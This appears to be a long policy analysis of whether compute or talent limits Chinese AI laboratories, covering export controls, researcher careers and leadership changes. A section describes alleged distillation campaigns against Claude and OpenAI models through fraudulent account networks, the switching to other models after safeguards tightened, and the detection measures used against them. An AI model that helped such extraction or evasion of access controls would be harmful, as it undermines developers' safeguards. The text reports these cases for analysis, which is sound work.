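The rules on overseas data centres changed separately. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that a Chinese company still needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad. Renting chips remained mostly legal until November.

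Most of these changes were poor tests of whether compute is the binding constraint. After the 2022 rule, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, so their supply hardly fell. The 2023 rule restricted supply more, but companies had stockpiles and could buy smuggled chips or use data centres abroad. The H20 ban lasted about three months and affected a chip much better suited to running models for users than to training them.

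After four years of chip controls, Chinese models do not visibly lag further behind American ones than before, which is some evidence that talent matters more than chips. But Chinese models might have caught up completely without the controls, and Chinese companies found other ways to get much of the compute they lost.

Economists would normally test the effect of a chip restriction with a difference-in-differences design. They would compare the change in output after the rule among Chinese research groups that relied on the restricted chips with the change among similar groups that didn't. If output grew by 10% in the first groups and 25% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be a 15-percentage-point reduction in output growth.

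October 2022 is a difficult date for this method because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, which drew money and people into the research that needs the most chips. Output is also hard to measure. Papers are easy to count, but a laboratory's staff could publish more while its main model fell a year behind. Frontier models would be a better measure, but Chinese companies release too few of them for precise estimates.

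### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should be a better test, because it could remove much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes up around 30% of their total compute. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

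Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Running at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen model in about six months, but would need almost 11 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

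The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as a unit, so a laboratory might still rent small blocks of chips at unconnected sites. This would suit experiments, which can run separately, better than a large training run.

It is still unclear how much compute Chinese companies will lose. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it may approve some. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have trouble buying more chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal disputable, so operators may challenge them.

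The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. This may help the largest Chinese companies more than the start-ups. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could perhaps run more of its recommender systems on Nvidia chips abroad to free up chips in China for training AI models, while the start-up Moonshot has no comparable business to move.

### Early effects and forecasts

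The clearest early effects have been on the supply of new capacity. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told them that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had also begun looking for American customers, which suggests some operators did not wait for the February deadline.

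Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The new rule is unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay, because Z.ai would have needed to do most of the training before 19 November and the rule gave existing data-centre services another 90 days.

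DeepSeek also restricted free use of its chatbot in November, setting daily caps and ending very long conversations, reportedly to save compute (Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). A loss of chips could explain these limits, but so could growing demand for the chatbot.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Neither company had reported a delayed model.

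The most severe forecasts come from unnamed insiders. One told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. This forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, which is close to the worst case. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

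Moonshot and Z.ai could nevertheless provide a useful comparison in 2027. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad, and The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3, according to Cornelißen. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot slows down sharply after February and Z.ai doesn't, a compute shortage would explain the difference much better than a talent shortage, since neither company's research staff will have changed much.

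Competition for the chips in China may complicate the comparison, because a laboratory that never used a foreign data centre could also lose access to chips. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

The effect on China's overall lag would probably be smaller than the effect on Moonshot. The formulas used earlier to predict the lag from the compute deficit imply that losing 30% of China's compute would add 1 to 2.5 months, and losing half would add about 3 to 5. The lower figures assume that Chinese compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year after the loss, which the rule makes less likely.

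An extra month or two of lag would be almost impossible to detect, because the margin of error on a single model's score equals nearly three months of progress. The national lag also depends on whichever Chinese laboratory reaches a level first, so a late Kimi K4 would not lengthen it if Alibaba released an equally good model in the meantime. The release schedules of the most exposed companies should therefore be more informative than the national lag.

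### Distillation and the allegations

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks, saves its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also write new exercises or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers especially want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model takes towards an answer. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as one of the most expensive capabilities to develop.

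AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, but resellers offer it through networks of accounts that hide who the customer is.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

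The alleged scale was much larger by the summer. The table gives the totals from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, and the corresponding daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
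| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages are only roughly comparable, because a two-week count may cover DeepSeek's busiest period. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models.

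OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest model outputs. Constantin reports that OpenAI also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

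Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic knows how many requests it received, but it relies on private account data to attribute them to particular companies. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance says American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Without lawsuits, no court has tested the claims. But two rival American companies and several government agencies describe much the same behaviour, so the allegations are probably broadly right.

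### What distillation says about talent and compute

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they improved Chinese models. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total about 750 billion tokens, or around 2% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba apparently used to train its July 2025 model. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could replace much of the later work in which developers teach a model to reason, write software and use tools.

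That later work needs both chips and people. Without Claude's answers, a laboratory could pay experts to write examples, which takes skilled labour, or let its model attempt the same tasks many times and learn from the successes, which takes a lot of compute. Distilling therefore isn't evidence of which one a laboratory lacks. It may have enough of both and distil because copying good answers takes little of either.

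CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as a response to the chip shortage. It argues that China has the talent, energy and data to rival the United States, but a large and growing shortage of compute. The alleged distillation fits this explanation only partly. If a lack of chips were the main reason, the laboratories with the fewest chips should distil the most, but Alibaba, one of the best-supplied Chinese companies, had by far the most alleged exchanges. Its lead doesn't rule out a shortage of research compute, because Alibaba also has more money and more models to train, and serving customers takes up most of its Qwen team's chips.

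Some of the alleged use was for work that engineers and researchers would otherwise do. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and internal infrastructure, and to advance research on model architecture. American laboratories use their own models in the same way, so this use is poor evidence that Alibaba's staff are weak. If anything, it shows that a laboratory without access to the best models has less help than its competitors.

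Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. This argument is more convincing for training a model on Claude's answers than for collecting them. Claude produces the answers on chips that Anthropic pays for, so the Chinese company mainly needs accounts and money to collect them. Distillation is therefore partly a way to use American compute despite chip controls.

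Anthropic's other, stronger argument is that observers mistake the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories for proof that clever engineering can overcome the controls, when some of that progress came from American models. In the September advisory, the agencies make this charge about DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Caixin Global, they say that DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to generate training data for R1, and that its claim to have used very little compute was therefore false.

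If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's reported compute leaves out some of the compute behind R1's abilities. That wouldn't mean its researchers are weak, because they developed V2's compressed attention before the alleged campaign began, and a laboratory can't get a new model design simply by copying another model's answers.

### When American companies tightened their safeguards

Tighter safeguards are a better test of how much Chinese laboratories relied on distillation. Anthropic says it strengthened its detection systems when it released Claude Fable 5, and that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the saved text less useful for training. Z.ai reportedly stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

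One of the people who told Reuters about GLM-5.5's delay attributed it partly to tougher safeguards. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters. These accounts are anonymous, but they are more credible than a boast would be because they imply that the companies depended on their competitors.

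The reported delays suggest that outputs from American models were a scarce input in their own right, but Moonshot found substitutes quickly, which suggests that the loss was limited. If all the leading American companies closed off their models at once, laboratories would have to produce the same training data themselves. Those with plenty of chips should then recover first if distillation had mainly been saving compute, or those with the most experienced researchers if it had mainly been saving expertise.

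The safeguards and the new chip rule arrived within months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Moonshot depended on both foreign chips and American models, so a late Kimi K4 would not show which loss had done more harm. GLM-5.5 is slightly better evidence, because Z.ai missed its target before the chip rule could have had much effect.

### Beijing's refusal of H200 chips

The Chinese government has itself been keeping chips out of the country, most notably about 600,000 H200s that it reportedly held back in Hong Kong. This is an objection to the view that compute is the binding constraint, because it seems odd to turn away so many chips if Chinese laboratories are short of compute.

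Part of the answer is that the officials who refused the chips don't have to train models without them. Chinese companies clearly wanted more computing power, since they were rushing to secure capacity abroad and paying several times the American price for smuggled servers. Officials also have other aims. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and they have urged companies to buy Chinese chips.

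Self-reliance is probably the most important of these aims. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research. A company that buys H200s has less reason to buy from Huawei or to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. It also can't count on buying more Nvidia chips later. Washington banned the H20 and then permitted it within about three months, far less time than a company needs to plan and build a data centre.

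The refusal may also have slowed China's laboratories less than one would expect from the number of chips. The H200s would have increased China's compute by about a fifth, which by the earlier formulas would have shortened its lag by only about a month. A government that wanted its own chip industry could accept that delay even if it believed that compute was the main constraint on its laboratories.

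The chips could still have made a large difference to a single laboratory. A tenth of the shipment would have quadrupled DeepSeek's reported stock of about 20,000 chips. Officials who expected compute to decide the AI race within two years would have had good reason to let the chips in. Beijing's refusal is therefore some evidence that officials there don't consider the shortage urgent, although they could be wrong.

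Reuters reported the refusal on 5 November, before Washington announced the new rule. Chinese companies could still rent newer Nvidia chips abroad at the time, and losing that option would make the H200s more valuable. If Beijing approved the shipment after February, that would be good evidence that the shortage had become painful. Continued refusal would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that laboratories were coping or that the government was willing to let them fall behind.

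### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

The controls may also be helping China build a chip industry that would make them ineffective. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term but to give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. Laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips give Chinese chipmakers revenue and an incentive to fix their software. Z.ai's new data centre and Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers are small examples.

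Chinese chipmakers already have plenty of customers. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, Ho says, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Factories can't fill more orders until they have the equipment and memory they need, which US controls also restrict. Extra demand may speed up investment, but new capacity takes years to build.

It is also hard to say how much of the push for self-reliance the controls caused. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and it protects Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia by refusing H200s even when Washington allows their sale. But Beijing let companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely until the controls made supply unreliable. Kok and colleagues say domestic chips were once a back-up plan and are now a priority.

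Even if Huawei expanded production rapidly, it would struggle to make up for the November rule in 2027. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. To replace them within a year on top of its normal production, Huawei would have to make more than twice its expected 2026 output. To match the 2.8 million that the Institute for Progress had projected for the end of 2027, it would have to make more than four times its expected 2026 output.

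## What researchers' careers show about the depth of talent

If a lack of talent were holding Chinese laboratories back, we would expect them to struggle to find capable people at home and to rely on researchers trained abroad. Career records can test this without relying on what founders tell investors. DeepSeek is a convenient case because it names hundreds of its staff on its research papers.

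### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the names of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers, from its first language model to R1. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that lists authors' institutions, and used a script to arrange each person's institutions by date into a rough career history. They found profiles for 211 people and known institutions for 201.

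More than half of the 201 researchers had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and all but four had been affiliated with at least one. Forty-nine had spent time at a US institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had stayed in the United States for five years or longer, but only three of them still had a US affiliation in 2025.

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The update added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

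| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US institution | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Among the authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them returned to China. How long a person had stayed in the United States did not predict whether they returned.

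The update has no institutions for 85 of the 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China and 41% if all had been abroad. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the authors in the 2025 study without known institutions had published very little and were probably junior.

These results support Liang Wenfeng's claim that DeepSeek could train the people it needed. The number of authors grew by 133 in about a year, and the share whose careers had been entirely in China hardly changed.

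### Mistaken identities

Matching researchers to career records by name is risky, especially for Chinese researchers, because many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. If OpenAlex merges a DeepSeek author's profile with another person's, the author's record will include that person's employers and citations.

The 2025 study's data seem to link authors to the wrong institutions fairly often. The US institutions include Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre in Houston and Boston Children's Hospital, which is listed as one author's current affiliation. A few of these links may be real, but a children's hospital is unlikely to employ someone who builds language models.

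Sources also conflict on the core team's backgrounds. According to Zegart and Johnston, Zhenda Xie, who appears on every paper, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. The website College Towns, which looked into where DeepSeek's authors studied, reports that Xie was educated entirely in China. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad, while the 2025 study lists foreign experience for half of the 28 core members with known institutions, all of whom co-wrote the V2 paper. Liang may not have counted short visits, but they would have to account for many cases to explain the difference.

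The number of core team members recorded as having purely Chinese careers also fell between the two studies, from 14 in 2025 to ten in 2026. Both studies should cover the same 31 people, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Unless several of them took posts abroad while working on DeepSeek's models, the drop must come from changes in the data rather than in their careers.

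Mistakes like these mostly add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left, so the 53.5% figure is probably too low. The findings about US experience are much less reliable. Johnston and Zegart describe the 80 authors with US ties as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. But a profile that wrongly combines two people will tend to have more citations and more countries, so errors could produce some of this pattern.

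### What citations and author lists miss

Zegart and Johnston used citations to challenge the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. The median member of DeepSeek's core team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's average was higher, at about 4,400 against 1,554, because a few of its authors were very famous. However, these comparisons favor DeepSeek because they set its core team against everyone credited on o1, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

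The later jump in DeepSeek's median to 681 is weak evidence that its researchers improved. Johnston and Zegart attribute part of it to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 papers received. Each citation of the R1 paper counts for all of its roughly 200 authors, whatever they contributed. Citations are also a poor measure of skills that matter a great deal in a frontier laboratory, such as noticing early that a training run is going wrong.

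Author lists also mix different jobs. The V3 paper credits 148 people for research and engineering, 30 for data annotation and 17 for business and compliance. A compliance officer's lack of work experience abroad is not evidence that China can train frontier researchers. The R1 paper marks 18 people as core contributors, and The Economist found that none of them had a foreign degree. This is better evidence of China's ability to train such researchers than the share for all authors, although the group is small.

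### The researchers who stayed in America

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on a study by the Paulson Institute, a think tank, which took a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference and traced their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at US institutions at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang used personal websites, LinkedIn and other public sources to find out where those 100 were in 2025.

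Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The sample is small, so the true share still at US institutions could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. The study classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed with a US institution. But checking 100 people individually should produce fewer mistaken identities than matching names in a catalogue.

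This result is compatible with the finding that most of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Researchers who stay in the United States have little reason to appear on DeepSeek's papers, so its author lists don't measure how common it is to return. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 of them go home, 30 to DeepSeek. All the researchers DeepSeek hired from that group would be returnees, even though 90% of the group had stayed in the United States.

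70.3% is surprisingly low for a company based in China. Some of the other 29.7% may have left DeepSeek and moved abroad, but many are probably cases of mistaken identity.

The ten who returned may also have mattered more than ten researchers typically would. Two founded companies, one of them Moonshot, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. A 10% loss has little effect on how many researchers each country has, but it could matter a lot if China mainly lacks people who can lead a laboratory.

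### The growing number who never leave

The 100 people in that sample were already established in America by 2019, so their choices can't show what younger researchers would do. Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that more of the best Chinese graduates were staying in China from the start.

A larger study has since confirmed this. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, using the career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission platform (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

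Ma and Yang could trace only 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors, and those who fill in their profiles fully may not be typical. The Economist sampled 600 of the conference's papers at random and found a similar but smaller Chinese lead, 37% to 32%. Ma and Yang found that 69% of authors with a first degree from China now work there, up from 57% in 2022, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The Economist's figure for 2025 is 68%.

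Researchers returning from America can account for only a small part of this change. In the 2019 sample, 37% of the authors with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones. If a tenth of those at American institutions had moved back and nothing else had changed, the Chinese share would have risen to about 43%. Most of the rise to 69% must have come from newer researchers, who either never left China or returned soon after studying abroad.

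If the authors whom Ma and Yang traced are typical, about 10,500 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China. That is about 70 times the number of researchers and engineers credited on DeepSeek's V3.

But a NeurIPS paper has become a weaker sign of exceptional ability. The conference accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, four times as many as in 2019. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive companies. Google was the leading employer of NeurIPS authors in 2022, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are now the top two. That change probably reflects American companies publishing less as well as Chinese universities doing more.

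China's researchers are also younger. The Economist cites figures from the data company Digital Science showing that 47% of those active in AI in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West. China's current lead therefore looks less impressive, but the country should have many more experienced researchers in ten years if these students stay in the field.

### Returns from abroad

More Chinese researchers seem to be going home than before. In 2019, 12% of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad had returned to China. The Economist found that 28% had by 2025. The increase is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because it includes people who studied outside the United States or finished their degrees after 2019.

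The longest series covers all of science. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford study that followed 1.2 million scholars and counted those with Chinese names or backgrounds whose affiliation moved from abroad to China. The count rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The number of Chinese scientists working abroad presumably also grew, so the chance of any one of them returning rose by less than these counts suggest. The data end in the year ChatGPT came out, so they can't show whether the AI boom has drawn people home.

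Evidence about the past two years is more limited. Times Higher Education says that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left senior US posts for China in the first eight months of 2026, but they worked in many fields. The Financial Times has reported recruiters' accounts of AI researchers moving back. Recruiters hear about job changes early, but they each see only part of the market and earn money when people move. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people leaving American frontier laboratories for Chinese ones.

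Such a count would matter because costly efforts to bring experienced people home would be a sign that experience is scarce. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan, for example, offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. Stan reports that companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them from leaving.

However, these efforts are modest next to what Chinese buyers pay for chips. At the price Shenzhen traders quoted in October 2026, one server with eight B300 chips cost as much as 24 years of the Qiming Plan's minimum salary. The plan is also a government programme for scientists in general, so its salaries are a poor guide to what an AI company would offer someone who had helped train a frontier model.

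China attracts few non-Chinese researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way. China's laboratories therefore depend almost entirely on Chinese researchers, while American laboratories recruit from everywhere, including China. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China.

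Returning researchers can bring knowledge that no paper contains. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that she would worry most about tacit knowledge, such as knowing which research questions are worth asking. Dozens of people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 might have it. The Economist found that 15% of the model's 483 contributors, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Some worked in marketing or design, but even 20 or 30 researchers with experience of work on GPT-5's scale could make a big difference to a laboratory that had none. Pay is one reason for them to stay, since Lee says it is often two or three times as high in Silicon Valley as at China's large technology companies.

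### A wasteful way to produce talent

In *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, Qian thinks China's education system works by making huge numbers of children compete and discarding nearly all of them. Qian draws on personal experience of elite schools in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, and disputes the impression, which the growth in numbers can give, that the system reliably produces AI researchers.

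At Qian's middle school, more than 100 of the 650 pupils in one year won places on the coding team, and about 15 remained two years later. At high school, at least 400 pupils trained for the science Olympiads. Fewer than 30 could expect to reach the national stage, and fewer than five the national team. Pupils who dropped out late had missed so much ordinary teaching that they had little chance of catching up before the university entrance exam. Qian is mainly concerned about the harm to pupils, including burnout, self-harm and suicide.

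China may have far less talent than its number of science graduates suggests. Qian cites a 2021 study in which students at China's elite universities became much better at critical thinking and academic work over four years, while the average science or engineering student elsewhere gained almost nothing.

But Qian doesn't think China will run out of top researchers. Enough children enter the system for it to produce exceptional people even though it wastes most of the others, and Qian expects this to continue until the population shrinks drastically. The essay is a memoir of a few unusually good schools, so it can't show how much talent China loses. Still, it suggests that a country can have many excellent researchers without a good education system.

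The system may also select for the wrong qualities. Qian reports that a doctoral student in computer science at Zhejiang University must publish at least two first-author journal papers to graduate, and that young academics have about six years to meet strict targets or lose their jobs. These requirements give them good reason to choose projects that are certain to produce papers. This could help explain why Yao Shunyu sees many people in China who can improve a known method but few who will bet on an unproven one. DeepSeek's young staff, who came through the same schools and universities, are evidence that the damage isn't permanent.

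### Would more researchers help?

Given these numbers, a general shortage of capable researchers is unlikely to be holding back Chinese laboratories. A frontier laboratory needs a few hundred people, and thousands of researchers in China publish at the field's most selective conference. Most of DeepSeek's authors seem never to have worked or studied outside China.

Career records can't measure what additional researchers would achieve, which depends partly on whether a laboratory has chips to spare for them. Even if the records make a shortage of people look unlikely, they can't show that a lack of chips is limiting progress.

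DeepSeek may also be a misleading example. Suppose only 300 people in China could do frontier work and DeepSeek had hired 150 of them. Its staff records would look just as strong as they do now, but the next laboratory would have to choose from the other 150. DeepSeek's early stock of chips would have helped it attract the best people.

Judging the depth of China's talent pool would require tracing the careers of researchers at several Chinese laboratories, including weaker ones. If researchers at the fifth-best laboratory had records much like those of DeepSeek's researchers, the pool would be deep. For now, the best evidence of depth is that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have also built models close to the frontier, which would be difficult if DeepSeek had hired nearly everyone able to do it. Distillation weakens this argument somewhat, because training on a stronger model's outputs can help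 a laboratory approach the frontier with less expertise.

Career records are least informative about experience with the largest training runs. A NeurIPS paper may come from a student with eight chips, and neither OpenAlex nor a conference profile records who has rescued a failing training run on 20,000 chips. China could have more than enough good researchers and still not have 50 people with that experience, and another thousand conference authors would do little to fill the gap.

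## What changes of laboratory leadership show

According to the leadership argument, China has plenty of engineers who can reproduce and improve a known method, but few people who have directed frontier research and would commit scarce chips to an unproven idea. Training more students wouldn't quickly help, because people mostly learn to run a frontier laboratory by working closely with someone who already runs one, and most such leaders are in the United States.

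This would explain why some rich Chinese companies have done worse than poorer ones. Tencent has far more money and staff than DeepSeek, but by late 2025 it needed a comeback, according to 零态LT's *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026). If chips or the number of researchers decided everything, DeepSeek should have been the one trying to catch up.

### What a research leader adds

A leader's main job is to choose which experiments get chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 plausible ideas, 10 of which would work, and enough chips to test 20. If it picks at random, it will find two that work on average. Doubling its chips would raise that to four, and so would a leader whose picks are twice as likely to work. Hiring more researchers would mainly lengthen the list of untested ideas.

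Leaders also stop failing work. If 18 of the 20 tests fail and the leader halts each one halfway, the laboratory saves enough compute for nine more tests. Stopping successful work is harder. In 2019 Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of analysing how things are connected. It dropped both to work on large models, according to ChinaTalk's translation of Tang's AGI-Next talk. Researchers who had built their careers on those fields would probably not have made that choice on their own.

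A respected leader can also attract experienced people. Yao Shunyu hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, for Tencent in late 2025, according to labindex.pages.dev's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026). Tian Yonglong, a former colleague of Yao's who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had joined Tencent by July 2026. In September, TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reported Tian's promotion.

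Good leadership lets a laboratory get more from the same chips, so its effects look much like those of extra compute. A change of leader can separate the two effects only if the laboratory's compute stays roughly constant. The table lists four changes of leader and the main models before and after each.

| Laboratory | Change | Model before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui takes over model research, early 2025 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (January 2025) | Seedance 1.0 (June 2025), Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 (February 2026) |
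| Tencent Hunyuan | Yao Shunyu joins, December 2025 | HY 2.0 (December 2025) | Hy3 preview (April 2026), Hy3 (July), Hy4 (November) |
| Alibaba Qwen | Lin Junyang leaves, March 2026 | Qwen3.5 (early 2026) | Qwen 3.8 Max (by August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Guo Daya and other authors leave, late 2025 to spring 2026 | V3.2 (December 2025) | V4 (April 2026) |

### ByteDance's Seed group

Wu Yonghui spent almost 17 years at Google and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the Gemini models. 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026), drawing on reporting by LatePost and 36Kr, describes his work at Seed, ByteDance's model research group of about 1,000 people. Wu spoke individually to more than 100 core researchers and found many strong people whose teams cooperated badly. He divided the work into long-range exploration, the next generation of models and the current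 one, and pushed teams to share data and code. Some teams that had met every three months began reporting monthly.

Among individual models, Wu most clearly influenced Seedance, which generates video. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a researcher who had joined ByteDance straight from university, proposed training a version with at least 200 billion parameters. Colleagues preferred about 100 billion because they worried about the cost and the risk of failure. At the formal review, Wu and Zhou Chang, who ran visual generation, backed the larger model. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and attracted wide attention.

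According to the leadership argument, decisions like this are rare in China. But the idea came from a junior researcher, and Wu could approve it only because ByteDance had the chips. Doubling a model's size roughly doubles the compute needed to train it on the same data, so the better decision also came with more compute. Nobody outside ByteDance can tell how well a 100-billion-parameter version would have done. The general benchmarks used to measure the model lag also don't cover video.

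Wu's record on language models is more mixed. In the second half of 2025, training of a new Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months fixing it. Gu Quanquan, who left ByteDance in June 2026, recalled that Seed sometimes debated and tested technical proposals for months before choosing one that someone had suggested at the start. Three months is a long delay when China as a whole is only three to seven months behind. Better judgment might have saved some of that time, and so might enough spare chips to test all the proposals at once.

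Seed's staff was also changing before Wu arrived. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, began meeting AI researchers himself in late 2023, and the company hired Zhou from Alibaba in 2024. These recruits may account for some of the later improvement.

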